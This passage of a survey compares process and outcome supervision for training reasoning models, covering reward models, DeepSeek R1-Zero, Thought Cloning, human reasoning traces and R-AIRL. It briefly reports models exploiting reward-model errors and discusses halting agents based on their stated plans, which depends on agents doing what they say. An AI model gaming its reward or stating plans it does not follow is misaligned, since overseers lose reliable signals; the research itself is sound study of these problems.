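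| Exam | Outcome reward model | Process reward model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

The two reward models had trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison with small models. They used the large process reward model in place of human labellers to give the same solutions either step labels or outcome labels. Step labels gave better results at every dataset size. In *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), OpenAI said that process supervision had a "negative alignment tax", at least in mathematics.

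About six months before Lightman and colleagues' study, Uesato and colleagues found almost no difference in final-answer accuracy between process and outcome supervision. Both studies found that checking only answers lets faulty reasoning through. In Lightman and colleagues' small-scale test, outcome labels worked better when they came from the large reward model, which could reject a right answer with bad reasoning, than when they came from an answer key. The two studies' results on final answers probably differ because of scale and difficulty. Uesato and colleagues had step labels for only 1,560 solutions, about a fiftieth as many as Lightman and colleagues, whose own results suggest that a small amount of process supervision does about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision.

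Outcome labels also become less informative as problems get harder. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, a five-step solution is correct 59% of the time, but a 30-step solution only 4% of the time. Nearly every long solution is then wrong, so the label "wrong" provides almost no information, much less than the location of the first mistake.

In both the 78.2% result and the exam results, the reward model only chose among finished solutions, and GPT-4 was not trained on step rewards. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried step rewards in large-scale reinforcement learning and gave them up. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons: it was hard to define a step in general reasoning, it was hard to tell whether a step was correct, and the model being trained learned to exploit the reward model's errors. DeepSeek found process reward models good at ranking finished solutions, which fits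 Lightman and colleagues' result, but not worth the extra computation in training. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a model trained to judge steps is as open to gaming as one trained to judge answers, and proposes checking steps with ordinary programs where possible.

### The human ceiling

A learner that only copies people's steps will have trouble doing much better than people. AlphaGo started by learning from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned entirely by playing against itself and won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol.

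Some forms of process supervision limit a model's ability more than others. A model trained on people's judgements can outperform those people, because they can recognise better steps than they would think of. Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this. If the overseer knows the true value of taking each action and then continuing with their own policy, a model that always takes the highest-valued action does at least as well as the overseer from every situation, while perfect imitation only equals the overseer. But a model trained this way can't learn a move like AlphaGo's Move 37 if the overseer would score it as a mistake. Byrnes expects the resulting alignment tax to be very large for powerful systems, even if it is zero or negative for weak ones.

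DeepSeek made the most direct case against human steps. Its researchers suspected that human reasoning patterns limit what a model explores, so they trained a model called R1-Zero without any fine-tuning on worked solutions. For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts, and a program rewarded those with the right answer in the right format. Training compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

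Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose all 16 attempts have the right format, and four earn 1 for the answer while twelve earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the normalized reward is +1.73 for each right attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training then reinforces every token in a right attempt equally, including any in a faulty step.

During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a school math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had shown it how during this training. Its solutions also mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read.

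This is strong evidence that a model can improve greatly without new human demonstrations, but weaker evidence that human steps hold a model back. R1-Zero had already learned from a huge number of web pages and books, including a lot of worked mathematics, and DeepSeek credits this with enabling it to produce plausible attempts. When DeepSeek fine-tuned a model on a few thousand reasoning traces in a more human style, that model scored only 59.0% on AIME. DeepSeek attributed this to the small dataset, and after further training the final model, R1, reached 79.8%. On a Chinese olympiad test, R1 scored 78.8%, below R1-Zero's 88.1%.

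DeepSeek also objects that human solutions often leave out reflection and checking. This objection applies more to tidy solutions, which omit the dead ends, than to the way people think. Training on records of people's thinking would be a fairer test.

Copying steps worked very well when the steps came from a better source. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on solutions from R1, and it scored 72.6% on AIME. A model of the same size scored 47.0% after large-scale reinforcement learning. R1 had developed its reasoning through outcome supervision, and the smaller model learned to reason better by behavioural cloning of R1's solutions than through reinforcement learning of its own.

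Models have improved a great deal since R1, and by late 2026 AI systems had solved several famous open problems in mathematics. The claim that process supervision has no disadvantage in mathematics now looks doubtful. But a program can check a proof, and the original argument was about problems where no such check exists. Training on results is less useful for those problems. The stage of reinforcement learning that raised DeepSeek's AIME score from 59.0% to 74.0% lowered its score on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests, from 77.0% to 73.2%. For tasks without a reliable reward, DeepSeek went back to human-written examples and did only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

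Developers may still prefer to train on results wherever they have something to measure. Stuhlmüller and Byun noted that computer vision and language processing both began with structured systems, and that networks trained end to end replaced them. One reader of the post replied that anyone running a process-based system would face strong pressure to optimise it for the final score. Ought hoped that trouble with early advanced systems would push people towards process supervision, at least for high-stakes uses, provided it worked well enough by then.

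## Training models to copy recorded thinking

The most direct way to teach a model a process is to record the process and train the model to reproduce the record. This is easiest when the demonstrator is a program, and two early experiments with programs worked well. People's written thinking has been much harder to use, and it is still unclear whether the problem is the thinking itself or how people write it down.

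### Copying a search step by step

Planning programs supply many of the demonstrations in robotics. *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning* (Yang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022) points out that imitation learning usually keeps only the action the planner chose, not the calculations behind it. The paper's method, procedure cloning, trains a model to predict those calculations in order and then the action. Once trained, the model must produce the calculations itself, without the maps or simulators that the planner used.

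Let s be the situation, x₀ to xₙ the planner's intermediate results, and a its action. The model learns

p(a, x₀ … xₙ | s) = p(x₀ | s) × p(x₁ | x₀, s) × … × p(xₙ | x₀ … xₙ₋₁, s) × p(a | x₀ … xₙ, s)

Each factor is the probability of one prediction given everything before it, as in a language model. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the product, which is the sum of the log losses for the action and every intermediate result. Behavioural cloning, by contrast, learns only p(a | s).

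One of the planners was breadth-first search, which finds a shortest route by exploring outwards from the start, one step at a time. In the rabbit's maze, with the hazard in C treated as a wall, it works like this:

1. The search starts in A and marks it as visited.
2. It looks at A's neighbours. C is blocked, so it marks only B, and notes that it got there by going east.
3. From B it reaches D and notes the move north. The carrot is in D, so the search stops spreading.
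4. It traces its notes back from D to B and from B to A. The first move on this route is east, so the rabbit should go east.

Yang and colleagues saved copies of the whole grid, including the notes, as the search went on. Each copy depends only on the one before it, so a single neural network can learn to turn each grid into the next. In a new maze, the program applies the network repeatedly until the route traced back from the goal reaches the agent's square. The agent then makes the move written there.

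The researchers trained both models on up to 40 mazes and tested them on ten with new layouts. Procedure cloning achieved 100% success on the new mazes, while plain cloning fell to 0% after being nearly perfect on the mazes it had trained on. The likely reason is that a search spreads by the same short rule in every maze, which is to mark any open square next to a visited one. But the best move from a given square depends on the entire layout, so a plain clone has to work out the whole route in one step.

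Yang and colleagues also tried a clone that predicted the search steps as a side task but didn't use them to choose its action. This helped in small mazes but not in large ones, so most of the benefit came from using the steps to choose actions, not just from seeing them during training.

Compounding error is again a problem in long procedures, because the network computes each grid from the one before. Its perfect scores in unseen mazes suggest that it learned the search rule almost exactly, which is easier with a rule this simple than with most human reasoning.

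Procedure cloning can work with a record of only part of the calculation. In one task, two simulated robot arms had to sweep a pile of particles evenly into two bowls. The scripted demonstrator knew the exact position of every object, while the learner had only camera images and the positions of its own arms. Yang and colleagues trained the learner to predict the point the script was aiming for, such as the centre of the pile, and then the movement. With 1,000 demonstrations, it got 83.9% of the particles into the bowls, compared with 78.2% for the best earlier method. The gain was modest, but the training data needed only one extra point per step.

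In five miniature Atari games, the demonstrator was a planner that simulated many possible futures. The full search was too complicated to copy, so the model learned to predict the last screen of the future the planner chose, then the moves leading to it in reverse order, ending with the current move. It did better than models trained to copy only the planner's moves when the game sometimes randomly repeated the player's last action or became harder than in training. The planner struggled under those conditions.

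The method requires extra computation at every step, and an engineer has to decide how to write the demonstrator's procedure as data, which may take some trial and error. Yang and colleagues suggest asking human demonstrators to explain the thinking behind their decisions, but in all their experiments the demonstrators were programs.

### Thought Cloning

Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, put the intermediate steps into words. Each of their recordings has a mission m and, at every step t, an observation oₜ, a thought hₜ and an action aₜ. One network predicts the next thought. A second network takes that thought, together with the mission and what the agent has seen, and predicts the action. The loss for one run is

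L = − Σ [α log p(hₜ | m, o₁ … oₜ, h₁ … hₜ₋₁) + log p(aₜ | m, o₁ … oₜ, hₜ)]

where α sets how much the thoughts count. Hu and Clune set it to 2. If the agent gives the recorded thought a probability of 0.5 and the recorded action a probability of 0.9, that step adds 2 × 0.69 + 0.11, or about 1.49.

They tested this in BabyAI, a simulated grid of nine rooms containing coloured keys, balls, boxes and doors. The agent sees a seven-by-seven patch of squares in front of it and can't see through walls. One mission is to put a key next to the blue ball and pick up the green key, which may mean searching several rooms first.

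Hu and Clune generated the recorded thoughts automatically instead of collecting them from people. BabyAI comes with a program that can solve every mission, and they used fixed rules to translate its internal state into phrases such as "open red door to explore". They produced a million runs. To make the data more like real recordings, they added noise by giving each step a 1% chance of starting a stretch of one to six random actions with a random thought attached.

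| Training | Success on new missions |
|---|---|
| Thought Cloning | 96.2% |
| Plain cloning | 91.2% |
| Plain cloning, with as many parameters as Thought Cloning and twice as many runs | 92.7% |
| Thought Cloning's architecture, without recorded thoughts | 65.5% |

The last row is the control for thought supervision. It has the same two networks, but the first passes raw numbers to the second, and training adjusts both to predict actions. The 31-point gap overstates the benefit of the thoughts, because this control also did much worse than a plain clone a quarter of its size. Its architecture was evidently hard to train without thoughts. Compared with the enlarged plain clone, which is a better baseline, training on recorded thoughts roughly halved the failure rate, from 7.3% to 3.8%.

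The advantage over plain cloning grew on missions that had higher difficulty scores or needed much longer solutions than usual. Hu and Clune scored difficulty by counting one point for each simple task, two for each task of putting one object next to another, and one for each constraint on the order. Training missions averaged 2.7, and the harder ones scored up to 9. When the researchers replaced the agent's thoughts with those of the solving program, the agent succeeded almost every time, even on the hardest missions. It could carry out a good plan, so most of its failures came from choosing the wrong one.

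### Stopping a plan, and recovering from a bad one

An agent that states its plan before acting gives a monitor a chance to intervene. After training, Hu and Clune declared certain actions unsafe and halted the agent whenever its thoughts included a plan to take one. The unsafe actions they tested were touching anything red, picking up any ball, and picking up the object the mission asked for. In all three tests, halting the agent prevented nearly all the unsafe actions without changing its weights.

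This depends on the agent doing what it says. Thought Cloning encourages that because the second network learns to act on the thought, and the recorded thoughts accurately described what the solving program was about to do. If an agent were trained on the words of people who describe their plans inaccurately, it might learn to do the same.

Readable thoughts also helped Hu and Clune find a fault in their training. At first, the second network always received the correct recorded thought during training. The agent did well in training but often failed on its own. In one run, it mistakenly decided at step 53 to pick up a blue box and kept trying until the run ended at step 2,880. It had practised only with correct thoughts, so it had no experience of dropping a bad one, just as a model trained to copy a driver may have no experience of the edge of the road.

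When training switched suddenly from recorded thoughts to the agent's own, the agent got worse and began to produce nonsense such as "pickup door door". Training worked when it started with only recorded thoughts and gradually replaced them with the agent's own until none were left. The final agent still produced bad ideas, but it could drop them and try something else.

The demonstrators in both studies were programs. Their recorded thoughts used consistent wording, covered every decision and caused the actions. Hu and Clune hope eventually to train on online videos in which people talk while they play or work. They expect filters, or the amount of data, to deal with irrelevant remarks such as requests to subscribe. But filters can't restore the dead ends that people never mention, or correct the reasons that people make up afterwards.

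### Human solutions against a model's

Worked solutions in mathematics datasets are the closest thing to a large collection of recorded human reasoning. People wrote and checked them, so they ought to be good training material. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal et al., 2025) compared them with a language model's solutions to the same kinds of problem, including some that ended in the wrong answer.

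They had Gemma-2-27B-IT, a Google model, write 64 solutions to each training problem. Then they picked one with the right answer and one with the wrong answer where both existed. They fine-tuned smaller models on human solutions, on the right-answer set or on the wrong-answer set, and tested them on new problems from MATH, GSM8K and MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. For GSM8K the sets were small, with 594 solutions each, because Gemma seldom got those problems wrong. The scores are the best that each model reached during training:

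| Test | Model | Human solutions | Model's solutions, right answers | Model's solutions, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Gemma 2B | 17% | 23% | 19% |
| MATH | Gemma 9B | 30% | 34% | 32% |
| MATH | Llama 8B | 19% | 22% | 23% |
| MATH | Qwen 1.5B | 56% | 52% | 53% |
| GSM8K | Gemma 2B | 29% | 38% | 40% |
| GSM8K | Llama 8B | 39% | 58% | 59% |
| GSM8K | Qwen 1.5B | 70% | 70% | 69% |
| MBPP | Gemma 2B | 22% | 29% | 26% |
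| MBPP | Llama 8B | 40% | 49% | 43% |
| MBPP | Qwen 1.5B | 28% | 47% | 45% |

For Gemma and Llama, even solutions with wrong answers were better training material than correct solutions written by humans. Some of the gaps are small (two points on MATH is ten problems out of 500), but the order was the same on average when Chandra and colleagues repeated the Gemma 2B comparison with five random seeds. The gaps on GSM8K are far too large to be due to chance.

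Qwen is an exception on both mathematics tests. It scored slightly higher on MATH after training on human solutions than on Gemma's, and the source made no difference on GSM8K. Qwen already scored 53% and 69% on these tests before any fine-tuning, so Chandra and colleagues think it had little left to gain. On the programming tasks, it improved a lot after training on Gemma's solutions.

Gemma 2B and Llama may have learned very little from human solutions. With four worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, Gemma 2B scored 17% on MATH and Llama scored 19%. After fine-tuning on the 7,500 human solutions, their scores were the same.

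Solutions with wrong answers are useful because some of their reasoning can still be right. In one problem, a student chooses four courses from six, and must take English and at least one of algebra and geometry. There are three ways to take both mathematics courses, three to take only algebra and three to take only geometry, for a total of nine. One of Gemma's solutions divided the problem into these cases correctly but counted six ways for two of them, and got 15. Another counted the first case three times and got nine by luck. A program that checks only answers would keep the second solution and discard the first, even though the first has better reasoning.

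Chandra and colleagues read ten of Gemma's solutions that reached a wrong answer and found that six had only minor problems. Of ten solutions that reached the right answer, four had wrong reasoning.

### Does distance explain it?

Chandra and colleagues' main explanation is that human solutions differ more from what the model would write itself, which makes them harder to learn from. *Quiet-STaR* (2024) had already listed this as a drawback of human-written reasoning, along with its cost and the difficulty of going beyond problems the writers can solve.

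The loss at the start of training roughly measures how far the training text is from what the model would write itself. For Gemma 2B on MATH, it was 0.86 per token on human solutions and 0.57 on the larger model's solutions with correct answers. Gemma 2B therefore gave tokens in the human solutions a probability of about 42% on average, and those in the larger model's solutions about 57%.

To test the explanation, they had the larger Gemma model paraphrase the human solutions, keeping the same logical steps. This removed much of whatever was wrong with the human solutions. Fine-tuning on the paraphrases raised Gemma 2B's score on MATH from 17% to 20%, and Gemma 9B's from 30% to 37%, which was better than either set of model-written solutions. Qwen's score on the programming tasks rose from 28% to 46%, almost as high as with Gemma's correct programs.

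It's less certain that distance was what changed. Perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model, fell only 3% for the paraphrased mathematics solutions, from 3.996 to 3.873, while the larger student gained seven points. In the example Chandra and colleagues print, the paraphrase also spells out the formula for the area of a circle and adds a closing line in the format specified in the test prompt. More explanation or a more consistent format might account for part of the improvement.

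Another experiment shows that closeness isn't enough. The researchers told Gemma to write completely flawed solutions, with invented formulas and a wrong answer. One problem says that 32 gallons of lemonade take 24 lemons, and asks how many lemons 4 gallons take. The answer is 3, but the flawed solution brings in a square root and a cube root and arrives at 9.26. They mixed such solutions with correct-answer ones in different proportions and fine-tuned Gemma 2B on each mixture:

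| Share of completely flawed solutions | Score on MATH |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

When a quarter of the solutions were flawed, the model scored about the same as the 17% it reached with human solutions. When all of them were flawed, it scored below the 12% it had reached before fine-tuning. The flawed solutions were as close to the model's own writing as the good ones, with starting losses between 0.55 and 0.59. This suggests that a style familiar to the model can make up for some bad reasoning, but not when every solution is flawed.

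Correctness mattered more in Countdown too, where one wrong operation makes the final answer wrong. The three small models scored between 34% and 38% after training on solutions with right answers, but only between 16% and 21% after training on solutions with wrong ones. There were no human solutions to compare.

The models Chandra and colleagues trained all have between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters, and larger models may learn more easily from human writing. The scores also count only final answers or passed tests, so they don't measure whether a model trained on human solutions reasons more soundly when it gets the answer right, as the models of Uesato and colleagues did.

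### Structure and content

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, asked which parts of a reasoning trace a model actually learns from. They used QwQ-32B-Preview, a model that reasons at length, backtracking and checking its work before it answers. They collected 4,618 of its correct solutions, damaged them in various ways, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests:

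| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 56.7% |
| Undamaged traces | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong final answers instead | 63.1% |
| "Wait", "but" and similar phrases removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All thinking deleted, final write-up kept | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other solutions | 44.5% |

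Wrong numbers did little harm until every digit was random. Shuffling the steps wiped out the gain from fine-tuning, and shuffling only two-thirds of them still lowered the average score to 57.2%, barely above the score without fine-tuning.

The models trained on damaged structure learned what a reasoning step looks like but not how one step leads to another. After training on shuffled steps, one model opened more than 92% of its solutions with a word like "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. Models trained on solutions with steps mixed in from other solutions would announce a "Case 2" without a "Case 1".

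These results fit the experiment with flawed solutions. Replacing digits at random leaves the operations, their order and the reasons for them correct, whereas invented formulas destroy the argument even if the numbers look plausible. In both studies, the model could learn from examples with many errors within the steps, as long as each step followed from the last.

The row for deleted thinking is the most relevant to human demonstrations. Deleting the thinking leaves a correct, complete, step-by-step solution, much like one in a textbook, and training on such solutions made the model worse. The useful part was the exploration before the write-up, and human solutions normally leave it out. But the thinking in this experiment came from a model, so the result doesn't show that recorded human thinking would work equally well.

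### Asking people to write down how they thought

Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) tried training a model to copy recorded human thinking in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*. Volunteers, all with experience in competitive mathematics, solved 50 problems, most at the level of school olympiads, and wrote out their thinking in great detail. The researchers told them not to copy the style of reasoning models. The solutions averaged 2,679 tokens, far longer than textbook solutions.

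The researchers fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-32B on these 50 solutions and tested it on 256 hard competition problems. For comparison, they trained the same model on 50 solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview to the same problems, and on thousands of solutions by a model that doesn't reason at length.

| Training data | Number of solutions | Correct on a single attempt |
|---|---|---|
| People's thought processes, first version | 50 | 5.5% |
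| People's thought processes, fourth version | 50 | 4.5% |
| Fourth version, edited by a language model | 50 | 7.8% to 10.0% |
| Model without long reasoning | 2,499 to 4,953 | 11.1% to 12.4% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50 | 19.3% |

On this test, the model showed almost no sign of having learned from the human solutions. Without fine-tuning, the same base model scored 5.4% when its prompt included 20 of QwQ's solutions.

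The researchers revised the human solutions three times, but none of the revisions improved the score. First, they added headings to mark each phase, including "But wait..." where the solver hit an obstacle. Next, they added a stage in which the solver tries special cases first, as a teacher might suggest. Finally, they noticed that people tend to state a conclusion before the steps that led to it, because they write after they have solved the problem. They therefore rearranged the solutions into the order in which someone might have discovered them.

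Du and colleagues suspect that inconsistency is part of the trouble. Several people wrote the 50 solutions, each in their own way, while a model's solutions all resemble one another. Editing the solutions with a language model raised the score even though it shortened them, which supports this explanation, as does Chandra and colleagues' paraphrasing test. QwQ also had the advantage of belonging to the same model family as the student, so its writing was probably closer to what the student would have written.

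QwQ's incorrect solutions worked as well as its correct ones, at 21.2%, so accuracy doesn't explain their advantage. Du and colleagues also couldn't get the same effect by telling an ordinary model to doubt itself, backtrack and say "Hmm, let me see...". Nobody has identified what QwQ's traces contain that these other texts lack, though Li and colleagues' results suggest it has to do with how the steps connect.

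This is the most direct evidence so far on using human thinking as training data. It's discouraging, but the test was small. Fifty solutions may be too few when every writer has a different style. QwQ's 50 solutions didn't help smaller student models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, so success depends heavily on what the student model can already do. The volunteers' accounts were also partly reconstructions. Recording people while they work on the problem would avoid that.

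### Recording people as they work

Researchers have begun to make such recordings on a larger scale. For *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) had people think aloud while playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games with no instructions, so players have to discover both the rules and the goal. Players who stopped talking for about ten seconds saw an on-screen prompt to continue. The dataset has 144 successful runs by 64 people, with speech matched to 136,876 actions.

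These recordings contain much of what a finished solution leaves out. Liu and colleagues counted 1,002 attempts in which players failed to reach what they were aiming for, and the players recovered from 916 of them. One player thought an object was a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, tried to use it, and gave up the idea when nothing happened. When people were trying to learn something about a game, 41% of their actions were exploration with no particular theory in mind, compared with 11% for AI agents playing the same games. A model trained on the agents' records would have few examples of such exploration to copy.

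Speech still leaves out much of what people think. Liu and colleagues found only 15 cases in which a person accepted a false rule about a game, compared with 593 in 119 successful runs by AI agents. They think this is partly because the agents write their beliefs as explicit claims, while people don't voice every change of mind. The dataset also includes only successful runs, so it has no examples of players who never worked out the rules.

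Liu and colleagues used the recordings to study how people learn and didn't train a model on them. *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (2026) used recorded speech to build models of how people make decisions. Adding speech to the record of people's choices made the models better at predicting those choices. This is good evidence that the speech contains information about people's thinking, but it doesn't show that a machine can solve problems better by learning from the speech.

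Other projects record people's work without their thoughts. For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), researchers hired three qualified freelancers per task and logged what they did on their computers to compare them with AI agents. Cleaning out redundant actions cut the average from 5,831 actions per task to 981, so a model trained on the raw logs would mostly learn to predict redundant actions.

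Training on recordings of people's actions can improve an AI system's work. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) turned 39,000 tutorial videos of people using software into about 1.52 million training steps, and the resulting computer-use agent did better on tests. Tutorials suit this method because their makers want viewers to be able to follow them and the important actions are visible on the screen, whereas much less of a mathematician's work is visible on the page.

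*EgoTL* (2026) comes closest to testing whether recording people's thoughts as they work improves a machine's abilities. People wore cameras while doing household tasks, said what they were about to do, and explained the main steps as they went. Fine-tuning existing models on these recordings improved their planning of long tasks. But the training data combined the speech with labels giving real distances, so the improvement can't all be credited to the speech. Saying what one will do next in a household task is also easier than explaining how one found a proof.

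In a clearer test, researchers would record many people solving the same hard problems aloud. They would train one model on the speech and another on the finished solutions that the same people wrote. Since rewriting by a language model helped in the experiments by Chandra and colleagues and by Du and colleagues, they should also train models on rewritten versions of each. If the model trained on rewritten speech did best, the human thinking was useful, but its original wording had made it harder to learn from.

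## Inferring a reward for reasoning steps from worked solutions

Training models to copy people's written solutions has mostly worked poorly, probably in part because people word things differently from the model. Inverse reinforcement learning instead uses these solutions to infer a reward that ranks good solutions above bad ones. The model then writes its own attempts and learns to produce ones that score well.

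In the cookie problem, the recorded solution converts eight dozen cookies to 96 and divides by 16. A model that writes "eight dozen shared by sixteen is half a dozen each" is also right, but cloning teaches it to prefer the recorded wording at every token. A good reward would accept both solutions, and it could also score attempts that have already gone wrong, which the recordings don't contain. The model can then train on its own attempts (on-policy) without a person to mark each step or a stronger model to correct its text.

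Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning a Dense Reasoning Reward Model from Expert Demonstration*, developed a method that infers a reward for reasoning steps from worked solutions. They revised it in 2026 under the name R-AIRL. The method adapts GAIL and AIRL's adversarial training against a classifier to language models.

### How R-AIRL works

R-AIRL trains two language models together. The policy writes solutions, and the critic scores them. Each round goes like this:

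1. The policy writes several solutions to each problem.
2. A program sorts the examples. The demonstrator's solutions are positive, and so are the policy's attempts that reach the same final answer. Attempts with a different answer are negative. The program also makes extra negative examples by corrupting solutions, for instance by changing a plus to a minus or altering a number.
3. The critic learns to estimate, for each token, the probability D that it belongs to a positive example.
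4. A formula converts this probability into a reward: r = log D − log(1 − D).
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy towards higher rewards, and the next round begins with fresh attempts.

A token with D = 0.9 gets a reward of about 2.2, one with D = 0.5 gets 0, and one with D = 0.2 gets about −1.4. The critic has to keep learning because the policy changes. Otherwise, the policy would soon produce text unlike anything the critic had trained on, and it could learn to exploit the critic's mistakes.

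Each token's score also depends on the tokens that follow it. The program rescales the rewards by comparing attempts at the same problem, then adds the rewards of all later tokens to each token's own, multiplying a later reward by 0.9 for every token of distance. Suppose the last three tokens of a solution have rescaled rewards of 1, 1 and −3. Their totals are −0.53, −1.7 and −3, so training discourages the two acceptable tokens as well, because they led to a bad one.

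Fanconi and colleagues compare three reward densities. The dense version rewards every token, the interval version rewards each block of 15 tokens, and the sparse version gives even fewer rewards.

### Why a simple critic learns style

The first version of the method had no answer check. It labelled all the policy's attempts negative, including the correct ones, so the critic's job was simply to tell who had written a solution. The best possible critic for that job gives a whole solution the reward

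log p_demonstrator − log p_policy

where each p is the probability that the writer in question would produce that solution. This is the on-policy distillation penalty with its sign reversed. In theory, then, a critic can recover from recordings alone the signal that distillation gets from a teacher's probabilities. But the formula rewards anything the demonstrator does more often than the policy, whether or not it makes the solution better.

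Suppose 90% of the demonstrator's solutions start straight in with a calculation, while 90% of the policy's start by restating the question. The demonstrator is right 98% of the time and the policy 70%, and style and correctness are unrelated. The critic then compares two of the policy's attempts:

- A correct solution that restates the question is (0.98/0.70) × (0.10/0.90) ≈ 0.16 times as likely to come from the demonstrator as from the policy. Its reward is log 0.16, or about −1.9.
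- A wrong solution that starts with a calculation is (0.02/0.30) × (0.90/0.10) = 0.6 times as likely. Its reward is about −0.5.

The wrong solution scores higher, even though this critic judges both features perfectly. A real critic would probably do worse, because an arithmetic slip is harder to spot than how a solution begins.

Corrupted solutions help because they have the demonstrator's style but the wrong content, so style alone no longer identifies a positive example. In the paper's first version, they raised the GSM8K accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 31% to 49%. The answer check also makes style a less reliable signal, by adding correct solutions in the policy's own style to the positive examples. In a similar test in the revised paper, it raised accuracy from 31% to 56% without corrupted solutions. Fanconi and colleagues conclude that agreement on the answer is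 the key to a reward that follows the quality of the reasoning.

### Is this learning a process?

The answer check weakens the claim that R-AIRL learns what makes a step good from the demonstrator's steps, because it uses the demonstrator's final answer as an answer key, as outcome supervision does. The critic also gets no direct information about which steps are sound. Every token in a failed attempt counts as negative, including those in correct steps, so the critic can learn that those steps are sound only from similar steps in positive examples.

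This can work, as Uesato and colleagues' outcome reward model showed. But that means a critic that can judge steps may not have learned to do so from the demonstrations. Training a second critic on the policy's sorted attempts alone and comparing the two would show what the demonstrator's working contributes.

### What R-AIRL achieved

Fanconi and colleagues tested the method on three models and three sets of questions. Besides GSM8K, they used MMLU-Pro, which has exam questions from many subjects, and MedReason, which has medical questions. The scores below are averages over the three models, with one attempt per question.

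| Training | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | MedReason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 71.1% | 49.7% | 70.8% |
| R-AIRL, sparse | 85.6% | 49.1% | 71.2% |
| R-AIRL, interval | 78.1% | 46.9% | 70.6% |
| R-AIRL, dense | 64.2% | 45.6% | 71.2% |
| Reward for a correct final answer | 88.0% | 53.0% | 74.6% |

The best version of R-AIRL beat fine-tuning in seven of the nine combinations of model and question set. The sparse version also beat it in those seven, but the dense version did in only four. Outside GSM8K, none of these wins was larger than 2.5 points, which is about the margin of error. An ordinary reward for correct answers beat every version of R-AIRL in all nine combinations. R-AIRL is therefore hard to justify for training on questions with known answers, because its sorting step already uses the answers that the simpler method needs.

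Dense rewards sometimes hurt performance badly. On GSM8K, the Qwen2.5-7B model scored 70.1% after fine-tuning, 85.8% with sparse rewards and 38.4% with dense ones. Fanconi and colleagues explain that when every token has its own reward, every error by the critic enters training and makes the policy's rewards noisy. The usual signs of progress can then be misleading. If the critic's accuracy falls towards 50%, the policy may have become as good as the demonstrator, or the critic may just be unreliable. In some runs, the learned reward kept rising while the number of correct answers did not.

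The gain of almost 16 points over fine-tuning is also hard to interpret because the paper's tables don't give the untrained model's score. In Chandra and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen model with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 69% on GSM8K before any fine-tuning, so a Qwen model nearly five times as large probably started well above that. The two studies sampled answers under different conditions, but a score of 70.1% after training on human solutions looks like a decline. If so, part of R-AIRL's advantage comes from avoiding it. R-AIRL's training curves still show some real learning, at least for the Llama model in the first version, which finished more accurate than it began.

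### The critic as a judge

Engineers can also use the critic after training to choose among several solutions. Fanconi and colleagues had each trained model write 16 solutions per question and kept the one with the highest average reward. This beat a random choice among the 16 in 26 of 27 settings. The Qwen model that dense rewards had damaged gained the most, 17.4 points, but still reached only 55.7%, well short of the fine-tuned model.

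A majority vote is the natural rival, because it needs no critic. When the researchers sampled solutions from the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B model, the better method depended on how many there were:

| GSM8K, gain over a random choice | 2 solutions | 16 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.3 points | 15.6 points |
| Highest reward from the sparse critic | 6.0 points | 11.3 points |
| Vote weighted by reward | 6.0 points | 16.4 points |

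The critic is therefore most useful when there are too few solutions for a meaningful vote. It also works outside the subject it was trained on. A critic trained on medical questions raised accuracy on GSM8K by 12.1 points, which suggests it learned more than the style of one set of demonstrations.

To test whether the critics could find errors, the researchers planted one mistake in each of a set of correct solutions and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. The best interval critic placed the drop within seven tokens of the mistake 86.1% of the time, but chance alone would give 56% because the solutions are short and the scores come in 15-token blocks. The best dense critic was much further above chance, placing the drop within one token of the mistake 65.8% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. However, the planted mistakes were changed numbers and swapped operators, the same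 kinds of corruption the critics had trained on. The test doesn't cover errors in which a solver chooses the wrong calculation but carries it out correctly.

### Two other ways to use demonstrations

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) presents RARO, which needs only the demonstrator's answers and has the model produce its own reasoning. Like R-AIRL, *rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) infers rewards from complete solutions, but it also rewards the policy directly for correct answers.

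| | R-AIRL | RARO | rePIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations contain | Working and answer | Answer only | Working and answer |
| Critic scores | Parts of a solution | The finished answer, beside the demonstrator's | Each token |
| Checks on final answers | Sort the critic's examples | None | Sort the critic's examples and reward the policy |
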